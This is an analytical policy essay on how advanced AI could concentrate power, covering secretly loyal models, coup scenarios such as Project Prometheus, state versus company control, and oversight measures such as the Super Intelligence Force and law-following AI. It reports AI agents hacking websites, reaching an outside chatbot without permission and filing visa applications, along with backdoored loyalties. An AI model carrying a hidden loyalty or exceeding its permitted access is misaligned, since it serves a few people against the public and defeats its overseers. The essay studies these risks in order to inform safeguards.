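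These experiments show that models can have hidden behavior that is sometimes hard to find, but they are not evidence that any company has tried to hide a loyalty in its products. The nearest real case is a deployed frontier model that, according to Kwon and colleagues, systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behavior was crude enough for outsiders to notice, and whether it counts as a secret loyalty depends on whether anyone intended it.

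### Exclusive access

A chief executive could gain a large advantage if few other people could use AI as good as his, even if the AI had no hidden loyalty to him. Forethought expects fewer companies to have access to the best AI, and fewer people within each company to be able to use it.

Only a few companies compete at the frontier of AI. Forethought found that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. It expected rising costs to reduce the number of competitors, and cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Several companies were still competing in early 2026, when the Pentagon was using models from four of them.

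A company's lead could grow once AI does most of the research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect an early advantage at that stage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". But to gain power this way, a company's leaders would need a lead over rival companies as well as the public, since a rival with an equally good internal model could expose a plot or help the government resist it.

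Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, for months by Forethought's estimate. The faster AI progresses, the larger the lead this delay gives them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every four months. At that rate, a company that waits four months to release a model is using AI roughly twice as capable as the public's. If capabilities doubled every month, the same delay would create a sixteenfold gap. Companies have no common standard for reporting on their internal AI, and they usually report on new models only at public release.

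AI companies already use AI heavily for internal work. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce what Pistillo and colleagues describe as a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. An executive who could direct that many agents without anyone else reading the instructions would have far more expert help than their critics.

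For now, many employees at AI companies can use the most capable models, sometimes with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as the models become more dangerous, but thinks chief executives could still demand unmonitored use to improve productivity or reduce legal liability. Heads of state could demand the same on national security grounds. The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos before its public release suggests a company's exclusive access may not last long once a government wants the model too.

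### Four routes to power

Supplying AI to the state is the route to power closest to current practice. If one company's AI is much better than its rivals', the military may buy most of its systems from that company, and no one else may be able to check them. The company could gain power this way without controlling any weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice, and officers plotting a coup hack it to tell the others, all at once, that the coup already has the army's support. A supplier could do the same if the AI were secretly loyal to it.

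This would exploit the expectation of victory, which Singh found to be central to human coups. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86 percent of the time, the option that their AI agent covertly favored. Officers deciding whether to join a coup would probably be more careful than trial participants and would call people they trust. The Pentagon also offers its staff models from several companies, and a company loses contact with its model once the model is running on an isolated network. But isolation would not remove a loyalty that the company had built into the model before delivery.

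A large lead in cyber capability could let a small group disable some of the military's AI systems and take over others. Forethought thinks this would be easier if AI from a single company had designed most of those systems, because they might share the same weaknesses. Pistillo and colleagues describe incidents in 2026 in which companies' internal AI agents tried to hack government websites and other firms. No executive is known to have ordered those attacks, and websites are much easier targets than a military. The military would also have capable AI of its own, unless the company had withheld its most advanced systems.

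Private military production is the only one of the three military routes that doesn't require the state to automate its forces first. Building an army today takes many workers and a long time, so a government would notice. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces its employees with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build a swarm of small drones, which attack key military and government officials.

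The factories in this scenario are legal and make ordinary goods, so the company has little to hide until it converts them. But the scenario requires an industrial base unlike any that exists today, with robots that can do almost any factory job, and a government that lets one company become that powerful before it acts.

Company leaders could gain power through wealth and persuasion, without using force. A leading company can lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, buy up scarce chips and use its AI to plan political campaigns. Speaking from memory, Davidson cited two studies that put AI near the top percentile of human persuaders, though Filan understood that one of them would not be published. Davidson also accused Elon Musk of changing the instructions for xAI's Grok to make it promote political views Musk likes.

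This influence is often legal, which makes it hard to stop, but other people still make the decision. An executive who wants a law passed has to persuade a majority of legislators, who can change their minds, so *N*, the number of people whose agreement he needs, stays high. Influence is more dangerous when it prepares the way for another route to power, for example by leading a government to buy all its military AI from one supplier.

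### Project Prometheus

In Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus, one person holds the positions of both the official and the executive. In 2030 the US government brings all frontier AI development and the computing power it needs under one authority, and gives its appointed head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

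Reeves first acts out of fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead of everyone else that no outside organization can detect the loyalty. The military deploys the project's drones, tanks and communications systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

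The state formally directs the development and use of this AI throughout, so it is government-controlled, but neither the president nor Congress controls it in practice because they depend on Reeves to tell them what it does. They have the right to dismiss him because he holds a public appointment, but that right is useful only while someone else understands the project and armed people will enforce the dismissal. Neither condition holds by the time the robots reach the White House.

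The story depends on several failures of supervision. Nobody stops Reeves from replacing his staff, nobody outside can check his systems, and the military gets its equipment from a single source. A president who noticed the staff changes could still have removed him with a letter. But officials have already lost track of what people working for the government were doing with much simpler tools. Nearly a year after the DOGE team gained access to its data, the Social Security Administration did not know everything the team had seen and shared.

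A real project could have stronger rules than Prometheus, and today's Genesis Mission is a poor match for Prometheus because private companies supply the mission's leading models. The scenario is still a good reason not to equate state control with democratic control. Reeves has no more right to rule than a company's chief executive, but he has more authority to gather computing power and staff, and easier access to the armed forces.

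### When could a state stop a company?

A government has strong means of stopping a company. It can arrest the executives, freeze their accounts, seize the servers or order a utility to disconnect a data center, which is too large to hide or move quickly. Two bills before Congress would add emergency powers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give them to the commerce secretary and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security secretary.

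There is also little precedent for a company overthrowing a strong state. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its products to stage a coup. Manufacturers needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Companies have had more success against weak states, as when an American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country to protect its business. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led a Russian mercenary force, marched his own soldiers toward Moscow but gave up before he arrived. These precedents would be less reassuring if weapons became autonomous and one company supplied them all, because that company would need neither soldiers nor the help of other manufacturers.

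State power is also of little use if officials don't know that they need it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made the most extensive independent assessment of a company's AI research so far when it examined Anthropic in October 2026. Redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

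Even officials who know about a threat may be unable to act against it quickly. Disconnecting a company disrupts the state's own work if that work depends on the company's AI, and the Pentagon expected to need months to restore what Claude did for it. AI can also act faster than its supervisors. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot without permission in September 2026, a monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI wanted to stop that agent and owned the computers it ran on. A government that needed a court order, or faced a company that resisted, would take longer.

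A government could also choose not to act. A president who wants to use a company's AI against his opponents has reason to protect the company's chief executive. Each could offer what the other lacks: the president has legal authority and armed force, and the executive has the best AI and control over what it refuses to do. But each would then have to worry about whom the AI really obeyed.

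## Would one government project concentrate more power than several companies?

One government project would probably concentrate more power than several companies, though much of the difference would come from having only one project, whoever ran it. A chief executive can supply the advanced AI that a president lacks, and a president can supply the legal authority that a chief executive lacks. If a government runs the only advanced AI project, one organization already has both, and nobody outside it has a model good enough to check its work.

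Merging today's companies into a national project would change both who controls the AI and how many projects there are. Different combinations of the two have different weaknesses.

| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Run by companies | Rivals can expose each other, but the state can replace a company that refuses a request | The state can't easily replace the company, but no rival can check it |
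| Run by the state | Laboratories can test each other's models, but one president may be able to dismiss all their directors | No rival can check the project, and no outside owner can refuse a request |

### What disappears with the rivals

In their 2024 comparison of one Western AGI project with several, Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that competitors have the skill to find misconduct in another company's AI and a reason to publicize it. If a company's model secretly favored its chief executive when advising officials, a rival could win customers by proving it. In a single project, employees would be best placed to find such a bias, but they could lose their jobs for reporting it.

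Competition also gives a company some reason to build AI that serves its customers, because customers can leave. But they can respond only to faults they notice, so competition would do little against a well-hidden loyalty unless a rival or an auditor found it.

If one government project replaced several companies, the public would probably get worse AI, and get it later. Competing companies have an incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, but a single project does not. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of AI far more useful than today's chatbots, so a newspaper or an opposition party with a two-year-old model would struggle to investigate a government using the newest one.

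A well-designed project could reduce these losses. It could let many companies fine-tune its models (adapt them with further training) and compete to sell the results. The law could require it to publish what its AI can do, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson trust such rules less than competition, because a government can repeal a rule and a project with enormous power might ignore it, whereas a company that stops competing loses its customers.

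Competition can also fail without a merger if one company pulls far ahead of the others. The further ahead it is, the less a merger would add to the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making such a company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It could also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

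### Racing and theft

Supporters of a single project often argue that competition tempts companies to neglect safety. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. A government could instead slow rival companies through regulation. Companies also sometimes compete to look more responsible, by publishing safety research or scrutinizing each other's systems.

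The effect of a single project on a race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooling the companies' computing power extends the lead to a year. The project could then spend six months on safety tests and still be six months ahead. But China might pool its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, and the American project might lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

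A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, which spies might attack earlier and harder. The risk from insiders could also grow with size. If three laboratories with 2,000 employees each merged, a foreign service could still try to bribe 6,000 people, but any of them might now be able to reach the country's best model. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would protect the model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the means to keep trying.

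### What would change the verdict

Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Somebody who put it at 50 percent would give much more weight to slowing the race.

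They list other findings that would move them toward a single project:

- Only a single project could be made secure enough.
- Regulation could not stop dangerous racing between companies.
- China could not speed up in response to a merger.
- Somebody designed a single project with reliable protection against a coup.
- A merger was going to happen anyway.

Security is the best-supported argument for merging. But even if Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading laboratories, as *America's Superintelligence Project* claimed, a merger would not by itself remove the spies, because a national project would hire many of the same researchers.

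People who think a single project is inevitable usually argue that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the revenue and still make a profit. For example, if AGI brought in $500 billion and cost each developer $200 billion to train, two developers splitting the revenue equally would each earn $250 billion and keep $50 billion. In late 2026 the United States still had several leading developers.

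They also think that a project's design matters more than the number of projects. In one of their better designs, a central project does only the initial large-scale training and safety tests, then passes models nearly as good as its best to private companies to adapt and sell. In another, several companies develop AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. These designs are closer to each other than either is to a secret national laboratory or an unregulated race, because in both a public body can control the most dangerous step while companies compete to serve customers.

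### Bostrom's two vetoes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI with one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the arrangement in mid-2025 already roughly resembled this, so he is partly arguing against moving away from it.

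His main example is an American company called AGI Corp. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes each, and founders and other key parties could hold shares with a thousand. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The company would keep some data centers abroad to make a seizure harder.

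Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A national project would have a global score of about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes in it, while he estimates a score of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

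That comparison measures wealth more than power. Under Bostrom's illustrative voting rules, founders who held 1 percent of the shares, at a thousand votes per share, would have about 91 percent of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. But he says that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed, and he concedes that three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

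Bostrom's argument about concentration rests on "a kind of dual veto". In his model, the company can decline to build or sell something and the government can forbid it, so *N*, the number of people who must agree, counts the company's leaders as well as the officials. A state project needs only the government's agreement to build or use something. He also expects a company embedded in civil society to be more transparent than a project run by "the security state". However, the two vetoes offer no protection if the president and the chief executive want the same thing.

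### Can a company that lives on state contracts say no?

Bostrom's own account of the defense industry contains some of the best evidence against the company having a veto. The US government typically owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but it is the main buyer of advanced weapons. It also decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in factories and can make companies fill its orders ahead of others. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be even more exposed to seizure than weapons manufacturers, because they could make huge profits while employing few people, but he hopes that rich and influential shareholders would defend them.

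Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company's freedom to refuse the government depends on how much it needs government money. A company that gets 5 percent of its revenue from government contracts can turn one down, but few boards would risk doing so at 60 percent. Anthropic's new public shareholders bring it closer to Bostrom's model, but they could as easily press it to accept military contracts as to stay independent.

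Having more companies also makes abuse by a company easier to expose, but abuse by the government harder to block. Suppose that a government wants a model for an abusive purpose, and that each company has an independent 70 percent chance of refusing. A single company would block the plan 70 percent of the time. Four companies would block it only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴), because all of them would have to refuse. Now suppose that a company has hidden a loyalty in its model, and that each rival has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it. A company without rivals would have no competitor to expose it, but with three rivals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 66 percent.

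Bostrom notes that if one company gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may supply it, which is a reason to want only one leading company or very few. But in his single-company version, the government might hold back competitors, waive antitrust law and license only one developer. That company would depend on the government for its monopoly, so it could hardly refuse the government anything important.

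The government's veto is also stronger than the company's. One government order took Fable 5 away from every customer within a day, but a company cannot recall a copy of its model that already runs on a classified network. A company's veto is therefore much more effective over what the company builds next than over how the state uses the models it already has.

Bostrom suggests a technical way to give investors more protection. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. This would raise *N* considerably. But an American president is unlikely to let foreign governments shut down computers the military depends on, so the idea becomes less realistic as the company sells more to the state.

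The dual veto therefore offers some protection, mainly when a company has many private customers, no close substitute and courts that will enforce its rights. A state project would lack even that weak veto unless the law gave someone outside the executive the power to refuse.

### If the first developer could rule the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to prefer government leadership anyway. It starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI will effectively become a world government.

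The project would first have to choose its AI's principles, and its governing board would probably keep the final say when those principles were unclear. If the AI then improved very quickly into a superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm every other state and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever controlled the project would then decide what happened next, including whether to share power.

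Corporate boards were not designed for that kind of decision. A chief executive might outwit the directors, make a deal with them or ignore them once he had the AI. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought considers democratic government the best approach to political power tried so far. It also expects that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, but hastily and without involving its allies.

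Under this proposal, several democratic governments would share the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. The shares would be weighted so that small countries didn't get a disproportionate say. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Countries outside it would get major benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty.

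Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government. Its home state starts with far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. Choosing private development would therefore partly mean accepting a worse outcome if a developer did become a world government, in return for a lower chance of that happening. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a company had a 5 percent chance of becoming a world government and 80 percent of such cases ended in autocracy, the risk of autocracy by this route would be 4 percent. If a national project had a 20 percent chance and 30 percent of those cases ended in autocracy, the risk would be 6 percent. Slightly different guesses would make the company the greater risk, and Forethought offers no estimates of its own.

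Its argument also supports a shared project more strongly than an American one. A purely national project would have no stronger government above it and no partners with votes, but other countries could still restrain it by threatening war or cutting off parts for making chips. A coalition would be harder to threaten because it could include the whole chip supply chain. The partners' votes would therefore have to replace the outside pressure that their joining had removed.

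Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and limits them to this one scenario. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, it goes a little further and tentatively calls an international project the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. But it expects such a project to bring a greater risk of concentrated and abused power, and less innovation, than regulated private companies would.

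### Taking over the companies

Some people want the American government to take control of AI development without waiting for allies. Even Sam Altman, chief executive of the private company OpenAI, has said that a government project might be a better way to build AGI. His remark leaves open how officials would be kept in check.

Ackerman went much further in a column for the news outlet Zeteo in October 2026, which he republished with a new introduction on November 2. He wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners, because he sees AI as a weapon and its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He also distrusts the people who run the industry, and fears for jobs and for an economy that depends on an AI bubble. He cites a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting, under which, as he reads it, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously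 injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal, but the bill is an example of a company helping to write the rules it would have to follow.

His legal plan is weak. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the government would still have to pay.

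A seizure would also make the companies fully part of the security state, which Ackerman already complains they are becoming. The president would appoint the new managers unless Congress created a more independent owner, and staff who objected to an order would no longer have a private employer to back them. How much power a seizure concentrated would depend largely on whether the government merged the companies or kept them as rivals.

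In a June 2026 analysis for the R Street Institute, Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. His main concern is innovation. He argues that nobody knows in advance which products and technical methods will work, so companies have to find out by trial and error. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to decide which companies and methods deserved support. He also warns of dangers to free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

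Thierer is right that a government finds it harder to regulate a company fairly when it owns part of it. If the government held 10 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the government $5 billion. But his argument groups together different kinds of ownership. Non-voting shares would give officials a financial interest but no formal say over training, while full ownership would let them direct the AI. Competition also doesn't mean that companies would refuse to help an abusive government, because if one refused, the government could turn to another.

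### Shares, promises and a task force

American policy in late 2026 falls between these positions. In June, the R Street Institute cited reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies. A 50 percent stake with full voting rights could give the government the power to block almost any shareholder decision, whereas a share of the profits might give it only money.

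The White House accord of September 2026 does not change who owns the AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and that the administration was considering whether to turn it into binding rules. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump calls it "morally binding". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) says the companies promised to install internal controls that track what their AI can do, create teams for this work, cooperate with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams.

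When officials met the companies again on December 3, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Several of the Pentagon's suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, have not signed the accord, so a company can run AI services on classified networks without making these promises.

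Trump created the Super Intelligence Force a few days after the accord. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for all AI, not only for systems that surpass people. Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members.

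The task force covers a wide range of issues but has few powers. Officials said it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk, and under its charter it is to recommend improvements to the federal response within existing legal authority, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted the charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027, though the administration can extend the work or transfer it to an agency. The final report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on risk, including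 "model control and accountability".

The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The charter proposes examining whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times.

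The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits that involve AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation and before they seek charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

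### A check on the companies, or a partnership with them?

These measures add a modest check on the companies. An outside auditor may notice something that employees missed or kept quiet about, and officials can learn of a danger from an incident report in time to stop it. But the companies hire the auditors, and none of the commitments that the White House listed in December lets an auditor block a model's release. The number of people who must agree to a release is therefore about the same as before.

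Three officials with different functions now work in one group that answers to the president and his chief of staff. Ferguson's commission enforces competition and consumer law. Michael negotiates with AI suppliers for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that supported excluding Anthropic. Clayton's agencies have wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, which cites The Washington Post. An agency that evaluates a model before its release also learns early what the model can do.

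Anthropic is supposed to tell Michael promptly when its models misbehave, but he has already used the company's conduct as a reason to keep it out of defense work. A company in that position might report as little as it could. One that wanted more contracts might instead become unusually helpful to officials, in ways that nobody outside the government would see. Either response would make incident reporting less useful as a check.

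The overlap could be innocent, since AI affects many departments and somebody has to coordinate them. No public evidence shows that an official has offered a company leniency in return for political help. The companies still own their models and direct the training, so the arrangement is far from a state project. But it makes such a bargain easier for a president who wants one, because the officials who can buy a company's products, investigate it or recommend charges are in regular contact with each other and with its executives.

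Clayton has also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", the Hindustan Times reports. Hadshar and Davidson expected a similar attitude to make a national project reluctant to pause, but here it has appeared without such a project. A body whose purpose includes keeping America ahead has a reason to be lenient with the companies responsible for that lead.

Congress has had little part in this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, did not directly change the accord or the task force, because neither depends on a statute. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about six weeks before the task force's deadline.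 It could hold hearings, attach conditions to funding or require incident reports to go to its committees as well as to the executive branch. A new law, however, would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

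## Which safeguards hold under government control, and which under company control?

Most safeguards against the abuse of AI in state systems work only if the president can't dismiss whoever operates them. When a company controls the AI, the developer already has this independence, though the government can often replace a developer that objects. Under government control, Congress has to establish an independent operator by law.

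Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and steps that give more people the power to object. According to the report, a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but they are still likely to help because many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because removing some protections requires another party's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

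Whether a safeguard holds depends on how its terms are written. OpenAI's contract prohibits the Pentagon from using its models in autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. The Pentagon writes department policy, so it can loosen this limit without changing the contract.

### Several suppliers for critical systems

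Forethought wants militaries to develop AI systems with models from several independent projects, so that one developer's hidden loyalty or security flaw can't affect every weapon. American policy also favors several suppliers. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It calls for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

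The Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it could replace one that withdrew or objected. Suppose, for illustration, that it has three models, each with an independent 20 percent chance of carrying out a particular illegal order. The order has about a 49 percent chance of being carried out if an official may use whichever model complies, but a 0.8 percent chance if all three must approve it. The rule for combining the models therefore matters more than the number of suppliers, and the defense secretary can change that rule unless a statute fixes it.

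Several models may also depend on one company's software. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which the Army licenses to analyze satellite images and drone footage. It warns that such licenses discourage the military from learning to do the work itself.

This safeguard works better under company control, because rival state laboratories might all answer to the same president.

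### Limits on how much force one person can direct

Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Either orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or several senior officials would have to approve them, possibly with a judicial veto. Only the state can operate this safeguard, whether it built the AI or bought it.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, regulates their approval but not how many one person may command. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a person controlling each shot.

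Normally, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. Two officials take part both times, so the process needs four people. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review, so only two people are needed. The president can replace all of these officials.

Congress has made waivers more visible. Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, gives the department 30 days to notify the defense committees of a waiver and explain it in an unclassified document. An earlier NDAA requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Neither provision lets Congress block a waiver.

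NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive. Michael had told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The hearing also covered the Pentagon's request to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

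The defense bills for fiscal year 2027 would put more of the policy into law. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House committee's version required procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's version was more detailed. It included a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Senate bill would also permit a separate combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. That might concentrate expertise usefully, but it could also put many automated units under one commander, and a few obedient units may be enough for a coup.

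The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier.

### Models that follow the law

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed proposal for models that refuse illegal orders. They want AI agents to be loyal to the people who instruct them, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this benefits their principal and they expect to get away with it. The proposal is meant for agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert.

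A prison example shows why punishment after the fact may not be enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if an AI warden gave the order, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

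O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test agents before deploying them in sensitive roles and use only those that reliably follow the law. They compare this to the rules that keep certain lawbreakers out of the FBI and the armed forces. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for analogues to this arrangement in existing law, including Spain's.

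The agent would follow the most important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs like negligence. O'Keefe and colleagues think that obeying every law might be too burdensome, and they care much more about the agent obeying laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. The agent would read the law itself instead of relying on a fixed list of rules that developers had coded from statutes. It would also follow changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. It might sometimes take an action that it thinks could be illegal, since people can't always predict how a law applies either.

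When it is disputed whether an action is legal, an AI agent could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because that ties its decision to a human authority. When predicting, the agent could not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. Federal judges already do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law.

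Predicting how a court would rule is a seriously incomplete test of legality, because many laws that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. It also doesn't settle how much doubt should make the agent refuse. A sensible threshold would depend on whether the harm can be undone. An agent might process a disputed tax form despite a 40 percent chance that the action is illegal, since a court can order a refund, but refuse to fire on a crowd even if the chance is 10 percent.

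**Who decides when branches of government disagree.** The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually leaves this to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. Much of the proposal's value as a check on a president depends on the answer. If the agents must follow the president's interpretation, he can get them to treat an order as legal by finding a lawyer willing to say it is.

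Giving courts the final say creates a different danger, since one district judge might change the behavior of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, randomly drawn from around the country, hear such disputes first. Congress already uses three-judge panels for some election cases. A panel would limit the influence of one eccentric or corrupt judge, but someone would still have to decide what the agents do until it rules, and in a coup even a few hours' delay could determine the outcome.

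### Do commanders need an AI that always obeys?

The main military objection, which the Pentagon also raised against Anthropic, is that an officer has to know a weapon will work when needed. The White House says NSPM-11 requires "steerable, controllable" systems. An enemy could also exploit predictable refusals, for example by putting its launchers near hospitals if a defense system refused to fire there.

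One reply is that soldiers already have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, and armies still function. The limits would also come from laws passed by elected legislators, not from a company's preferences. Testing could show commanders in advance where a model is likely to refuse, and designers could set a high threshold for refusing to shoot down an incoming missile and a much lower one for refusing to use force against citizens at home. The reply is strongest for domestic orders, where there is usually time for a person to check the order and no foreign enemy to exploit the delay. In combat, a model that misreads the law could get people killed, and tests can't cover every situation.

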